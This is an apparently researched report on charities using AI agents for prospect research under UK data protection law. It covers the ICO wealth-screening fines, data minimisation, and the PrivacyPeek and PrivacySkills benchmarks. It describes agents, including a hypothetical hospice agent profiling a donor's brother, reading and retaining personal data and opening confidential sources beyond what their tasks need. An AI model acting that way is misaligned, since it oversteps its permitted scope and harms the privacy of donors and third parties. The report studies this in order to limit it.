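Martin is in the hospice's files because of a newspaper article about his sister. Obituaries, wedding announcements and the trustee lists of family foundations also add relatives to such files. A researcher may well want these names, because wealth often belongs to a family and one relative can introduce another. Agents are good at finding them. In Chen and colleagues' study, an average of 94% of the facts about family, friends and professional contacts were correct, and the people surveyed rated the sensitivity of this kind of information at 6.5 out of 7.

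Interdependent privacy refers to cases where one person's privacy depends on what others share. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open models understand it, using 97 synthetic scenarios in which somebody is about to share data about several people, such as a group photo or a contact list. Six models recognised more than 90% of the time that the data concerned more than one person. The models were worse at saying who the other people were, and seven scored below 74%. Five scored below 77% on whether the sharing would be appropriate, while the two largest Qwen models scored 91% to 96%.

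Those high scores are limited evidence of good judgment, because "no" was the correct answer in every scenario and a model that objected to all sharing would have scored 100%. The two large Qwen models identified the other people only 61% to 73% of the time, so they often objected without working out who would be affected. An agent needs to notice that Anne's record includes Martin before it can leave him out.

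The models in the test date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. They only answered questions and had no search tool or database. Hussain and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' answers to privacy questions did not reliably predict what they did when carrying out a task. An agent could correctly say that the story about Anne's walk also concerns her brother and still search for him in the next step.

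## The British fines for secret wealth screening

In 2016 and 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined thirteen charities for misusing supporters' details. Most had paid companies to estimate how rich their donors were or to find telephone numbers that donors had not given, and some had swapped donors' details with other charities. None of the cases involved an AI agent, but they are still the closest precedents for the hospice's use of one.

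### How the investigations began

In 2015 British newspapers ran stories about the pressure charities put on people to give. One was about a man with dementia who received some 700 approaches after answering a survey in 1994, according to IBB Law's *Two Major Charities Involved in “Wealth Screening” and Other Data Protection Breaches*. The ICO started investigating after these reports and discovered wealth screening in the process. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, later said her office had not known about the practice before the summer of 2015, according to Civil Society's *‘We didn’t know about wealth screening’ until 2015, says ICO* (2017).

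The ICO (2016) announced the first two fines in December 2016: £25,000 for the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, and £18,000 for the British Heart Foundation (BHF). In April 2017 the ICO (2017) fined eleven more charities a total of £138,000. Civil Society's *Key findings from the ICO's investigations into 11 charities* (2017) and PwC's *Enforcement Tracker 2017* summarise many of the figures in the penalty notices, which ran to hundreds of pages.

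| Charity | Fine | Wealth screening | Data matching | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSPCA | £25,000 | 7 million people | Probably over 1 million people | Up to 794,768 records a year |
| British Heart Foundation | £18,000 | Over 5 million people | Over 700,000 people | Over 1 million records |
| International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW) | £18,000 | 466,206 people | 220,286 telephone numbers | 4,948,633 records |
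| Cancer Support UK | £16,000 | None | None | 3,075,550 records |
| Cancer Research UK | £16,000 | 3,523,566 people | 678,887 telephone numbers | None |
| Guide Dogs | £15,000 | 1,770,221 people | 248,094 telephone numbers | None |
| Macmillan Cancer Support | £14,000 | 2,188,508 people | Several hundred thousand records | None |
| Royal British Legion | £12,000 | 2,445,670 records in 2014 | About 900,000 records | None |
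| NSPCC (child protection) | £12,000 | 2,105,145 records in one exercise | 246,751 people | None |
| Great Ormond Street Hospital Children's Charity | £11,000 | About 795,000 records a month | 208,000 dates of birth | 910,283 records |
| WWF-UK | £9,000 | 643,531 people | 55,684 people | 174,512 records |
| Battersea Dogs' and Cats' Home | £9,000 | None | 385,709 records | None |
| Oxfam | £6,000 | None | 267,521 records | None |

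One person could appear in several records, so the rows are hard to compare. The fines also do not follow the numbers closely. Cancer Support UK was fined the same amount only for sharing data as Cancer Research UK was for screening 3.5 million people and matching their telephone numbers.

The ICO found that all three practices broke the first two of the eight principles in the Data Protection Act 1998, the law at the time. The first principle required personal data to be used fairly and lawfully, and the second limited the purposes it could be used for.

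### Wealth screening

A charity would send a screening company its supporters' names, addresses and giving history. According to the ICO, the company used public sources to investigate their income, property, lifestyle and friendship circles, and estimated how much more they might give. It could also identify people likely to leave money in their wills. The hospice's agent screened Anne in much the same way.

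Charities screened far more people than they meant to approach. In one exercise, the NSPCC had 2,105,145 records screened, and the company marked 3,217 of them as belonging to millionaires. The charity contacted 493 of those people because of the mark. The RSPCA repeatedly screened its entire database of seven million supporters. It told the investigators that the practice was common and that it had no plans to stop, although it had suspended screening by August 2016.

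The charities' privacy notices did not tell donors about wealth analysis. The ICO held that the analysis was unfair because supporters would not expect it and had no chance to object. It also held that the analysis was incompatible with the purpose for which the charities had collected the data. According to PwC's summary of the IFAW and NSPCC cases, supporters had given their details so that the charity could process a donation and, if they agreed, send them marketing.

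### Data matching

Twelve of the thirteen charities had also paid companies to fill in details that supporters had left out. A company might use an old telephone number to trace a new one, or an email address to find a postal address. The trade called this tele-matching when the missing detail was a telephone number.

The ICO fined Battersea and Oxfam only for tele-matching. Battersea sent 740,181 records for matching, got matches for 385,709 and contacted 229,476 people. Oxfam's fine covered the phone numbers it had used for marketing calls since 2011. The ICO was also concerned about Oxfam's text messages to donors, but did not base any of the penalty on them.

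Two thirds of the phone numbers that Guide Dogs bought were on the Telephone Preference Service, a register for people who do not want unsolicited marketing calls. The charity relied on consents supplied by the matching company, but these mentioned only "third parties", not Guide Dogs. Until the summer of 2015, it did not check the matched numbers against the register before calling.

Matching also went beyond contact details. Guide Dogs paid to find out which of its donors had signed Gift Aid declarations for other charities but not for it, so that it could write to them about the tax relief. Most of those donors probably had no objection to Gift Aid, and the extra money cost them nothing, but they had not told Guide Dogs what they had given to other charities.

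The ICO found that matching without consent was unfair and incompatible with the purposes in the charities' notices. The RSPCA could not produce a record of how many people it had affected.

### Sharing through Reciprocate

Reciprocate was a scheme in which charities swapped supporters' details to find new donors. The company Response One had run it since 1998, and Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) reported that it involved more than 60 organisations and 30 million records. A typical record held a name and address, the date and size of the last gift, and whether the person gave regularly or had signed up for Gift Aid.

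IFAW disclosed 4,948,633 records through Reciprocate and a similar scheme between 2011 and 2015, some probably more than once. Donors had to write to IFAW to opt out, and the ICO called the charity's privacy notice "unduly vague". Cancer Support UK's records went mostly to other charities, but also to a health supplements company and firms running lotteries and prize promotions.

The RSPCA and the BHF let supporters opt out of having their data shared with "similar organisations". The RSPCA did not know which charities belonged to the scheme, so it could not tell whether it was sharing data only with similar ones. Civil Society's *RSPCA and BHF wrongly disclosed personal data of millions of donors* (2016) reported that the RSPCA also shared the details of 15,028 people who had opted out, in batches on 12 occasions. The charity said someone had made the wrong dataset available, and it reported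 the mistake itself, but the ICO held that a charity of its size should have checked.

WWF-UK had been more open. It told donors in its notice that it might swap data with "carefully selected organisations" so that each could write to the other's supporters, and it gave them a box to tick if they objected. The ICO still found the sharing unfair, most likely because the notice gave donors little idea that their data could go into a pool with dozens of members.

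### Whether screening was unlawful in itself

The December fines did not amount to a ban on wealth screening, though some fundraisers feared they did. Denham (2017), in *Fundraising and Regulatory Compliance Conference*, told charity trustees and fundraisers that no clause of the Act prohibited screening, and that the charities had broken the law by failing to tell donors clearly about it. ACEVO, an association of charity chief executives, recorded the ICO's answer to a delegate at the same event: "Wealth screening in and of itself is not unlawful." A charity had to inform donors before it began screening them.

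Denham said that announcing an unfair use of data would not instantly make it fair. She did not forbid charities to read public sources, but she said that publicly available information was "not fair game", because a charity that collects it must treat it fairly and tell people how it will use it.

She was stricter about data matching, and found it hard to imagine how searching for telephone numbers or addresses that people had not shared could be fair. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, the penalty notices required specific and informed consent, given through a positive choice, for data sharing. On its reading, screening did not need explicit consent if the privacy notice was clear enough and the charity shared no data.

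Other official statements blurred these distinctions. After the first fines, the Charity Commission and the Fundraising Regulator jointly told charities to stop any of the criticised activities for which they lacked explicit consent. MacQuillin, who runs a fundraising think tank, reported that an ICO representative had told university fundraisers to forget anything they read about a prospective donor through a search engine. Taken literally, that would have ended web research on prospects. *ICO fines for data protection breaches*, an account by the law firm Farrer & Co, found observers divided on whether screening was safe without consent.

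The ICO later gave universities more detailed guidance under the GDPR. It accepted that sorting a database by postcode might intrude very little, but thought profiling people with information they had not supplied would probably need their consent. It still held Denham's view that data matching was unfair in most cases, however clearly a university explained it.

### Why the fines were small

At the time, the ICO could fine an organisation up to £500,000. Denham said she had cut the charities' fines significantly because large ones might add to donors' distress, and donors would not like their gifts to be spent on a regulator's penalty. The ICO said the fines could have been ten times as large in similar situations. The RSPCA's fine came to about a third of a penny for each supporter it had screened.

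PwC lists other points in the charities' favour. The charities whose cases it describes in full had cooperated and taken remedial action, and they were raising money for the public good. The ICO also accepted that their methods may have reflected common practice in the sector, though it called them "mistaken and unlawful". The ICO treated the years the practices had lasted and the money they had brought in as aggravating factors.

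Two months before the first charity fines, the telecoms company TalkTalk was fined £400,000 after hackers accessed its customers' data. Blake Morgan's *ICO fines charities for fundraising data breaches* argues that the charities' fines, though smaller, were still very significant because the charities had acted deliberately to raise more money, while TalkTalk's fine followed a security failure.

### The charities' objections

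The BHF called the findings "wrong, disproportionate and inconsistent". Its chief executive said the ICO had praised its data handling as recently as June 2016, according to Charity Times' *BHF and RSPCA disappointed by ICO decision*. The praise is awkward for the regulator, which by then had known about wealth screening for about a year. But it does little to help the BHF's legal case, because it did not change what the charity had told its donors.

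Critics also asked how the ICO knew what donors expected. Perhaps donors assume that a charity will work out how much to ask them for next time. Denham's evidence was weak. "Have I done a focus group with fundraising supporters? No, I haven't," she told the conference. She pointed instead to complaints and conversations with individuals, even though her office argued that most of the people affected could not have known about the screening. Her better argument was that donors should decide for themselves what they find acceptable, and that the charities had not given them the chance. MacQuillin, one of the sharpest critics, conceded that undeclared screening looked like a breach whatever donors expected, since the second principle limited charities to using data for their stated purposes.

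The complaint that the ICO treated charities more harshly than businesses has some merit. Denham replied that companies at least describe how they use people's data in their terms and conditions, "even if it is written in legalese". That is a low standard, because few customers read them. In March 2017 the ICO fined the airline Flybe £70,000 and Honda £13,000, but for unsolicited emails, not customer profiling.

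MacQuillin worried more broadly that the ICO was using data protection law to impose its own view of how charities ought to raise money. He pointed to its language about "exploiting supporters" and abused trust. UK Fundraising (2016) similarly accused the regulator of writing tabloid headlines before it had published its reasoning. The ICO's tone probably made it harder for fundraisers to see what they could still do, but it doesn't affect whether the privacy notices were adequate.

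Neither the RSPCA nor the BHF appealed. Both said that even a successful appeal could cost them more than the fine, according to Civil Society's *British Heart Foundation and RSPCA will not appeal ICO decisions* (2017). They got a 20% discount for paying early, and a small group of supporters offered to cover the BHF's reduced penalty of £14,400. Because Denham had kept the fines low, they were hardly worth contesting, so no tribunal tested her reasoning in those two cases.

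### How far the cases apply to an agent

The 1998 Act is no longer in force. The ICO now enforces the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018, as its *Data Protection Fining Guidance* sets out. The maximum fine has risen to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The new law keeps the principles of fairness and purpose limitation, so the reasoning about hidden screening still applies, although the old decisions are not binding.

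Another difference is that staff at the fined charities had ordered the work, whereas the hospice's manager never chose to have Martin researched. The ICO called the breaches deliberate because the charities had meant to do what they did, even if they had not meant to break the law. But in the cases that PwC summarises, the ICO had a second ground, that the charities should have known there was a risk of a breach. That ground fits a charity that gives an agent an open-ended goal and access to the web.

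The RSPCA case is a closer parallel. The charity shared the details of 15,028 supporters who had opted out. Nobody there seems to have decided to do this, but the ICO still blamed the charity for not checking. An agent that works from the wrong export of the donor database could repeat the mistake.

The cases fit Anne better than Martin. Screening and matching began with lists of people who had already dealt with the charity, and a better privacy notice could have reached them. Martin has never given the hospice his details, so he has had no notice to read. But the hospice also did not take data he had supplied for a donation and use it for something else, and that kind of reuse was central to the ICO's finding about purpose.

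| What the charities did | What an agent does that resembles it | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Had companies estimate the wealth of whole donor lists | Looks up Anne's house and relatives, then scores her | Staff ordered the screening of existing donors under the 1998 Act; the agent chooses its own searches and adds 160 strangers |
| Bought telephone numbers and other details that donors had left out | Finds a contact address its owner did not offer, as the AI Village's agent did with Rob Pike's | The charities ordered matches in bulk for people they knew; an agent may find one address in passing, for someone who has never dealt with the charity |
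| Swapped donors' details through Reciprocate | Sends Anne's name and town to a search company, or passes her profile to another charity's agent | Reciprocate's members wanted new people to ask for money; a search company is only answering a query, so the second act is much the closer match |
| Shared the details of people who had opted out | Researches or contacts someone whose refusal is missing from the file it was given | The RSPCA's staff had at least chosen to share a list; an agent can go on to find the same person again on the open web |

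## How much data a task justifies, and how much agents take

The ICO fined the thirteen charities for using donors' details in ways they had not properly explained. But a charity that explains everything can still break the law by collecting too much data. The data minimisation principle limits what the hospice's agent may read and record about Anne and Martin, whatever the hospice tells them.

### The legal test

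Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes it is processed for. The UK GDPR uses the same wording.

1. State the purpose. It has to be specific enough to leave something out, and "raising money" leaves out almost nothing about a rich person. The hospice could instead write that it wants a list of up to 30 local people who could each give £10,000 or more to the new wing, so that the manager can decide whom to approach.
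2. Ask which data that purpose needs. The hospice does this for each kind of fact before the agent starts, by asking whether the manager could still get her list without it.
3. Refuse the rest. Leaving a fact out of the finished profile is not enough, because reading and storing it already count as processing.

"Necessary" is a little less strict than it sounds. Recital 39, part of the GDPR's introductory text, allows processing only if the purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means". The hospice therefore doesn't have to choose an impractically slow method just because it uses less data. But a fact that only makes the research more convenient still isn't necessary.

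Having "adequate" data can mean collecting more of it. The hospice's agent confused Martin with his namesake because it had too few facts to tell them apart. His company's registration number would have been enough to distinguish them, without his home address or date of birth.

### Why an open goal weakens the test

The second and third steps only work if the purpose is clear. "Find people who might fund it" gives the agent a result to reach but doesn't limit the data it may use. The agent has to decide what is relevant as it reads each page. The goal also doesn't include a stopping point, such as a target of 30 names, so the agent can always look up more people, including the relatives of people it has already found.

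In its January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO warned that organisations might set their purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent could do. The hospice, for example, can't predict which pages its agent will read, so it might put "any research that supports our fundraising" in its privacy notice and treat every search, and any fact the agent finds about Martin, as covered.

The ICO recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of the work. The hospice could separate drawing up the list from preparing to meet the people the manager picks. Information that the hospice rules out at the first stage may be justified at the second, which involves five people instead of 200.

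The ICO also says organisations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". It compares this rule to least privilege, the security principle that each person or program gets only the access its job requires. The hospice could give its agent the names, towns and gift totals of its larger donors and withhold the rest of the database, including the notes of conversations. Anne's £50 gift was probably too small to put her in that file, and without her record the agent would be much less likely to find Martin.

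The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access agents should have. Some wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can see, and perhaps to grant more access once it had proved reliable. Others preferred wide access from the start, because context helps an agent learn and perform better. They are probably right about performance, but the legal test is whether the data is necessary. Reliability doesn't meet that test either, since handling a hundred donor records without a mistake doesn't increase an agent's need for the next donor's medical history.

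The ICO warned that an agent may infer special category data even when its purpose doesn't involve any, and told organisations to assess this risk. If the risk exists, an organisation needs a legal ground, one of the extra conditions in Article 9 of the GDPR, and a way to make people aware of it, or it can use technical measures to stop the agent from making such inferences. The hospice could foresee such an inference because so many of its supporters are bereaved.

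### Guidance since January 2026

According to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the ICO stated that its January report was not guidance. In May the ICO (2026) promised to work during 2026/27 on dedicated guidance on agentic AI and a code of practice for AI. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that new regulations now require the ICO to write the code, which will also cover automated decisions.

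Part of the code will draw on draft guidance about automated decisions and profiling, according to the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update March 2026* (2026). The ICO (2026) consulted on that draft from 31 March to 29 May. The draft may not help the hospice much, because it concentrates on rules for automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Being listed as a possible donor rarely has such effects.

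The regulator turned its attention to agents more publicly in October. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reported. The ICO also invited evidence on agents and data protection until 20 November, according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

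The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, is the closest of these documents to fundraising, because advertisers also use AI to choose an audience from what it infers about people. The regulator found that agents create no new set of data protection requirements for advertising. The code and the guidance on agents had not yet been published, so a charity that starts using an agent now has to apply Article 5 without them.

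Spain's AEPD gives more specific design advice. It tells organisations to build agents that collect only strictly necessary data, use it only for the stated purpose, and minimise it at every step, including in memory and reasoning. It also notes that an agent's logs may hold data on people who should not be in them. Martin becomes one of those people as soon as the agent opens the story about Anne's walk. The AEPD's guidance does not bind a British hospice, but it interprets the same legal wording.

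The AEPD endorses a security rule called the Rule of 2 as a minimum safeguard. Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should combine at most two of three things: reading material from sources nobody controls, access to sensitive information, and automatic action. The hospice's agent combines all three, since it reads the open web, opens the donor database and writes to its own memory, which the AEPD counts as an action. Removing its access to the database would satisfy the rule and reduce the data in use, but the agent could still collect details such as Martin's divorce, which it found on the web.

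### Which facts the hospice can keep

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes an item of data in a task's minimum scope only if the task would fail without it. This excludes facts that merely confirm something or add context. The table applies this test to the hospice's narrower purpose, a list of up to 30 local people who could each give £10,000 or more.

| Field | Kept or refused | Reason |
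|---|---|---|
| Past gifts | Keep gifts to the hospice, and large gifts to similar causes that the person announced | They are the best evidence of both means and interest. Refuse gifts that reveal religion, politics or the donor's own health |
| Employer | Keep for people who own or run a firm; refuse for others | Martin's firm is the main sign that he could give £10,000. Anne's job would add little to her giving record |
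| House value | Refuse for the list | It mostly confirms wealth that gifts or a company already suggest, and the owner of an expensive house may have little cash |
| Illness in the family | Refuse | The manager can choose whom to approach without it. If the relative is alive, it is also that relative's health data |
| Children's school | Refuse | School fees hint at wealth, but less intrusive facts do too, and this one concerns children |

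Martin's file would then hold little more than his name, town, firm and announced gift. By comparison, the strongest agents in Chen and colleagues' study found about 100 facts per person.

A prospect researcher would probably object most to losing house values. Without them, the agent would miss a retired teacher who inherited a large house, because she has no company and may never have announced a gift. The word "reasonably" in Recital 39 gives the hospice some room to argue for collecting a broad price band, and only for people who have shown another sign of interest in the cause. An exact valuation for all 200 people would be much harder to justify.

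The hospice doesn't need to know a diagnosis to be humane about when it sends appeals. An appeal that arrives a month after a funeral can hurt, but if Anne tells a fundraiser that her mother has just died, a note not to write to her this year is enough to avoid that.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that the person who owns a piece of work set its minimum scope with someone responsible for data or privacy, rather than leaving this to the agent. At the hospice, the manager and whoever handles data protection would write the table before the first search. They would also have to decide what "refuse" means for a web page. A database can return only two fields, but the newspaper story about Anne's walk also mentions the illness. The agent will see that detail when it reads the story, even if it doesn't search for the illness or record it.

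### How often agents read more than they need

*PrivacyPeek* also measures how well agents stay within such limits. Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,182 cases across 16 areas of work, in which an agent must complete an ordinary task, such as reporting a patient's test results or checking a loan application. The agent has eight tools for reading, searching and sending information. Before testing any model, the researchers fixed the sources, data fields, period and file format that each task required, and checked that an agent could finish without going beyond them. Nobody attacks or tricks the agent, so any excess results from its own choices.

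In one case, the task required two laboratory values. The database tool could return either those two fields or the whole record. Claude Sonnet 4 requested the whole record, which also contained the patient's national identity number and home address. In another case, the same model had to check the status of Sarah Kim's loan application. Its search also returned the record of another applicant, Omar Hassan, which showed that his immigration status was unclear. Both applicants are fictional, but Hassan is in a similar position to Martin, because the agent learned something about him while handling someone else's application.

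The main measure is the content exposure rate, or CER:

CER = (1/N) × Σ CER_c

N is the number of cases. CER_c is 1 if the tools returned any item in case c that the researchers had listed as outside the minimum scope, and 0 otherwise. The rate is therefore the share of cases in which the agent took in at least one of these needless items. A case counts the same whether the agent took in a single address or a complete medical file, and needless items that are not on the list are not counted. Data that the agent read but never used still counts, as it does under the law.

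| Model | Tasks completed | CER | CER with a privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.48% | 6.77% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.32% | 10.58% | 6.85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.76% | 15.99% | 9.98% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.53% | 18.36% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.70% | 20.56% | 11.77% |
| Qwen3 30B | 79.95% | 21.07% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.76% | 27.75% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.61% | 29.44% | 16.75% |
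| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.03% | 48.22% | 36.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.46% | 51.95% | Not tested |

All ten models took in data they didn't need. An agent that refused every task would score zero, so the researchers also calculated the rate for completed tasks alone. For every model, that rate was between half a point and three points higher.

Models that completed more tasks generally also collected more needless data. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82, where 1 would mean both measures ranked the models identically. Much of this correlation comes from the four models that completed the fewest tasks, which also had the four lowest exposure rates. Among the other six, the correlation is only 0.14. GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with well under half its exposure rate. A charity can therefore get a capable agent without accepting a high rate of needless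 data collection, but it would have to test agents to find one.

In almost two thirds of the cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 took in needless data, its final answer disclosed none of the protected facts. But the data was still in its context. When the researchers switched off the tools and asked a question aimed at the protected fact, the model revealed it in 88% of the cases where it had collected needless data. At the hospice, a manager could read a profile of Anne that left out her depression, while a colleague who opened the same session could ask about it and get an answer.

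Written instructions helped somewhat. Zhang and colleagues tested three system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. The most effective one described the model as a privacy-aware assistant, listed the protected kinds of data, and instructed it to refuse requests to confirm such records about a named person. This lowered the CER by 3.73 to 12.69 percentage points in the five models tested, but more than half of the original exposure remained in every model. The prompt's wording may partly explain this, because it prohibited exposing sensitive data but not reading it.

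The records are synthetic, but many describe patients, customers or applicants, so they are fairly similar to a charity's files. The larger difference from fundraising is that every case has a precise task and a known way to complete it with less data, while the hospice's agent has neither. Its exposure rate could well be higher, but nobody could calculate it until the hospice had written down a minimum scope, which it would also need for an audit.

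OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models tested here, and the table gives mixed evidence about what to expect from newer ones. GPT-5.1 collected less unnecessary data than GPT-4.1 and completed more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collected slightly less than its predecessor but completed fewer tasks.

### Which source agents choose

An agent can often find the same fact in several places, some of which expose much more than others. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents choose between them. Each of its 55 tasks lacks one piece of personal information, which the agent can get by asking the user, checking a public source or opening a confidential one, such as a mailbox or medical record. All three give the same answer. For example, an agent booking a taxi from the airport can find the arrival terminal on a public flight-tracking page, or in the user's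 travel account next to their passport details.

The team ran five models whose weights anyone can download, with 3,300 valid runs for each model in each condition. The table gives the average share of runs in which an agent opened the confidential source.

| Condition | Runs using the confidential source |
|---|---|
| No privacy guidance | 30% |
| Urgent request | 30% |
| User unavailable | 45% |
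| Instruction to prefer the least intrusive source | 29% |
| Label on each source showing how intrusive it is | 23% |
| Instruction and labels together | 15% |
| Instruction, with the labels for the user and the confidential source swapped | 34% |

The agents gained nothing from the confidential source, because the other two were sufficient. The models' rates ranged widely, from 10% for gpt-oss-120b to 45% for Gemma 4. The rate for gpt-oss-120b was low mainly because it tended to ask the user. When the user couldn't answer, its rate rose to 42%, close to the others. This could easily mislead a charity that tested an agent with a staff member at the keyboard and then left it to work overnight.

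The instruction to prefer the least intrusive sufficient source lowered the average by only about one percentage point on its own. Labels alone lowered it by seven points, and the two together lowered it by 15, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. A plausible explanation is that the instruction gives the agent a reason to consider intrusiveness while the labels identify which source is intrusive, but Biéchy and colleagues did not establish the cause.

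When the labels were swapped, so that the confidential source was marked "minimal" and the user "extreme", agents opened the confidential source more often than with no guidance. Two of the five models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron, accounted for most of the increase. The agents were therefore not just responding to a reminder about privacy, and a charity that labels its files has to label them correctly.

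An agent may also need to see labels before it opens a source, because by the time it reads a warning inside the text, the text is already in its context. In 44 of the *PrivacyPeek* cases, the sensitive text itself carried a warning such as "confidential". Seven of the ten models disclosed protected facts more often in those cases than in the rest. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that warnings increase disclosure, but it gives the hospice no reason to rely on the word "confidential" inside Anne's notes.

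Even with both kinds of guidance, agents opened a confidential source they did not need in about one run in seven. Other researchers have built controls that don't rely on an agent's restraint. ToolMinimize, for example, rewrites an agent's tool calls before they run.

Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, are newer than any in *PrivacyPeek*, but all five are small compared with the leading commercial systems. The results also varied with the kind of data. Three of the five models opened the confidential source in more than 60% of runs when the task was to work out someone's habits from their records, the category closest to prospect research. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory because each category had only five tasks.

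The tasks are synthetic and involve only the user's own data, so they don't test what an agent does about relatives or strangers. This affects how far the ranking of sources applies to fundraising. Biéchy and colleagues treat asking the user as the least intrusive choice, but here the user is the hospice's manager, who has never heard of Martin. Asking Martin would mean contacting him. The next choice in the ranking is a public source, labeled "low", so an agent that followed the labels would go next to the newspaper story about his sister's walk.

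## Consent, legitimate interests and telling the person

Even if the hospice cut Martin's file down to his name, town, firm and announced gift, it would still need a legal ground for holding it. Article 6 of the GDPR lists these grounds, called lawful bases, and an organisation must have one before it starts processing personal data. Most of them don't fit prospect research. The hospice has no contract with Martin, no law requires it to research him, and nobody's life depends on the result. In practice it has to rely on his consent or on its own legitimate interests.

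### Why consent rarely fits

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Martin has never heard of the hospice, so he can't have given it any such indication, and Anne can't consent for him. When he announced his hospital gift, he let people read about it, but he did not agree that another charity could put it in a file.

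Before the hospice could write to Martin for permission to research him, it would have to do that research to pick him out as someone worth asking.

Anne is easier to ask, because the hospice has her address. A donation form could ask whether the hospice may research her finances, as long as she could refuse and still give, and could change her mind later. The question would have to be specific, because a box labelled "keep me informed about your work" does not cover an agent looking up her house and her relatives.

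Many charities would rather not ask donors for consent, probably because they expect them to say no. That is a poor reason to choose legitimate interests instead. According to Civil Society's *ICO releases GDPR legitimate interest guidance with fundraising example*, the ICO recommends that basis where people should reasonably expect the use and are unlikely to object. A charity that expects donors to refuse has some evidence that neither condition is met.

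### The three steps of legitimate interests

Article 6(1)(f) allows processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the organisation or someone else, unless the person's interests, rights and freedoms override them. The organisation must therefore have a legitimate purpose, need the data to achieve it, and check that the person's interests do not outweigh its own. It must do this weighing itself, whereas the other lawful bases presume that the interests are already balanced, as the ICO's *What is the 'legitimate interests' basis?* explains.

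Britain has added a lawful basis called recognised legitimate interests, which doesn't require an organisation to weigh its interests against the person's. But it covers only a fixed list of public-interest purposes, according to Freeths' *ICO publishes new guidance on recognised legitimate interests*, and fundraising is not on the list.

The EU's Court of Justice applied the full test to a nonprofit in a case about the Dutch national tennis association. In June 2018 the association sold its members' details to two sponsors. A sports shop received names and addresses for a leaflet. The country's largest gambling provider also received dates of birth, telephone numbers and email addresses, for a phone campaign. Some members complained, and the Dutch data protection authority fined the association €525,000.

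The Dutch data protection authority argued that an interest is legitimate only if the law itself protects it. The European Court of Justice disagreed in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), holding that even a commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful. The court was stricter about the other two conditions. The tennis association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted their details passed on, which might have served its purpose just as well. The Amsterdam court hearing the case also had to consider whether people joining a tennis club would expect the association to sell their details, and whether calls from a gambling company could harm them. The judgment does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

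### The test for Anne

Raising money for a new wing is a legitimate purpose. The UK GDPR now names direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest, according to Mondaq's *New and updated UK guidance on recognised legitimate interest*, and the ICO counts fundraising as direct marketing. The hospice still has to pass the other two steps.

Necessity is harder to show than it looks, because the hospice can contact Anne. The reasoning in the tennis case suggests that it should tell her what it plans and let her choose. Donors may rarely give a useful answer about how rich they are, which would justify getting the estimate from somewhere else, but the hospice could still ask her permission first.

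Anne's gift partly supports the hospice's case in the balancing test. The GDPR's introductory text gives weight to an existing relationship, and the ICO's worked example of legitimate interests in fundraising is a charity that sends appeals by post to past donors who have not objected. Reading Anne's giving record and sending her a letter about the wing should therefore pass the test.

In guidance for universities published by IDPE, an association for fundraisers in education, the ICO maintained its view from the 2016 and 2017 fines that donors would not reasonably expect wealth research. The hospice could change that expectation by telling Anne clearly in advance and letting her opt out. Otherwise, researching her wealth fails the legitimate interests test.

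### The test for Martin

The purpose is the same, but the hospice can't ask Martin's permission before it has identified him. One less intrusive option is for the manager to ask Anne to pass on an invitation to anyone in her family who might like to see the plans. Martin could reply or ignore it without the hospice opening a file on him. For one brother, that might work as well as research. But it would not find 160 strangers, most of whom have no link to a donor, so the hospice can argue that it needs a small amount of data about each.

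Martin's case becomes harder than Anne's at the balancing stage. He has no relationship with the hospice, and under the tennis judgment courts should consider what people expect, the scale of the processing and its effect on them. He might expect charities to notice his gift and his firm, but he would hardly expect one to reach him through a story about his sister's walk and record that his mother's death might make him generous. According to the ICO's *How do we apply legitimate interests in practice?*, organisations should judge such expectations objectively, so the manager can't rely on her own belief that most people would be flattered.

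The hospice's relationship with Anne therefore helps it in the balancing test but weakens its claim of necessity, because it could have asked her. With Martin, necessity is easier to show but the balancing test is harder to meet. A file with the four facts from his business and his own announcement could pass if the hospice tells him about it promptly, but the profile the agent produced would not.

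The hospice also has to weigh its interests against Martin's before its agent starts searching. It can assess the four kinds of fact it listed in advance, but not Martin's divorce. If the agent records the divorce, the hospice has no reasoned case for holding that information.

### A nonprofit that sorted Twitter users by politics

EU DisinfoLab, a small Belgian nonprofit that studies disinformation, also profiled strangers using what they had published. It used data on 55,000 Twitter accounts to study who was driving the French debate in July 2018 about a scandal involving an aide to President Macron. It sorted more than 3,300 of the accounts into four groups by their politics. Critics attacked the work before it was finished. To defend it, EU DisinfoLab and one of its volunteers, Nicolas Vanderbiest, each posted spreadsheets of the underlying data online. These included some real names,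 and profile texts in which users had mentioned their religion or sexual orientation. The French and Belgian regulators received more than 240 complaints.

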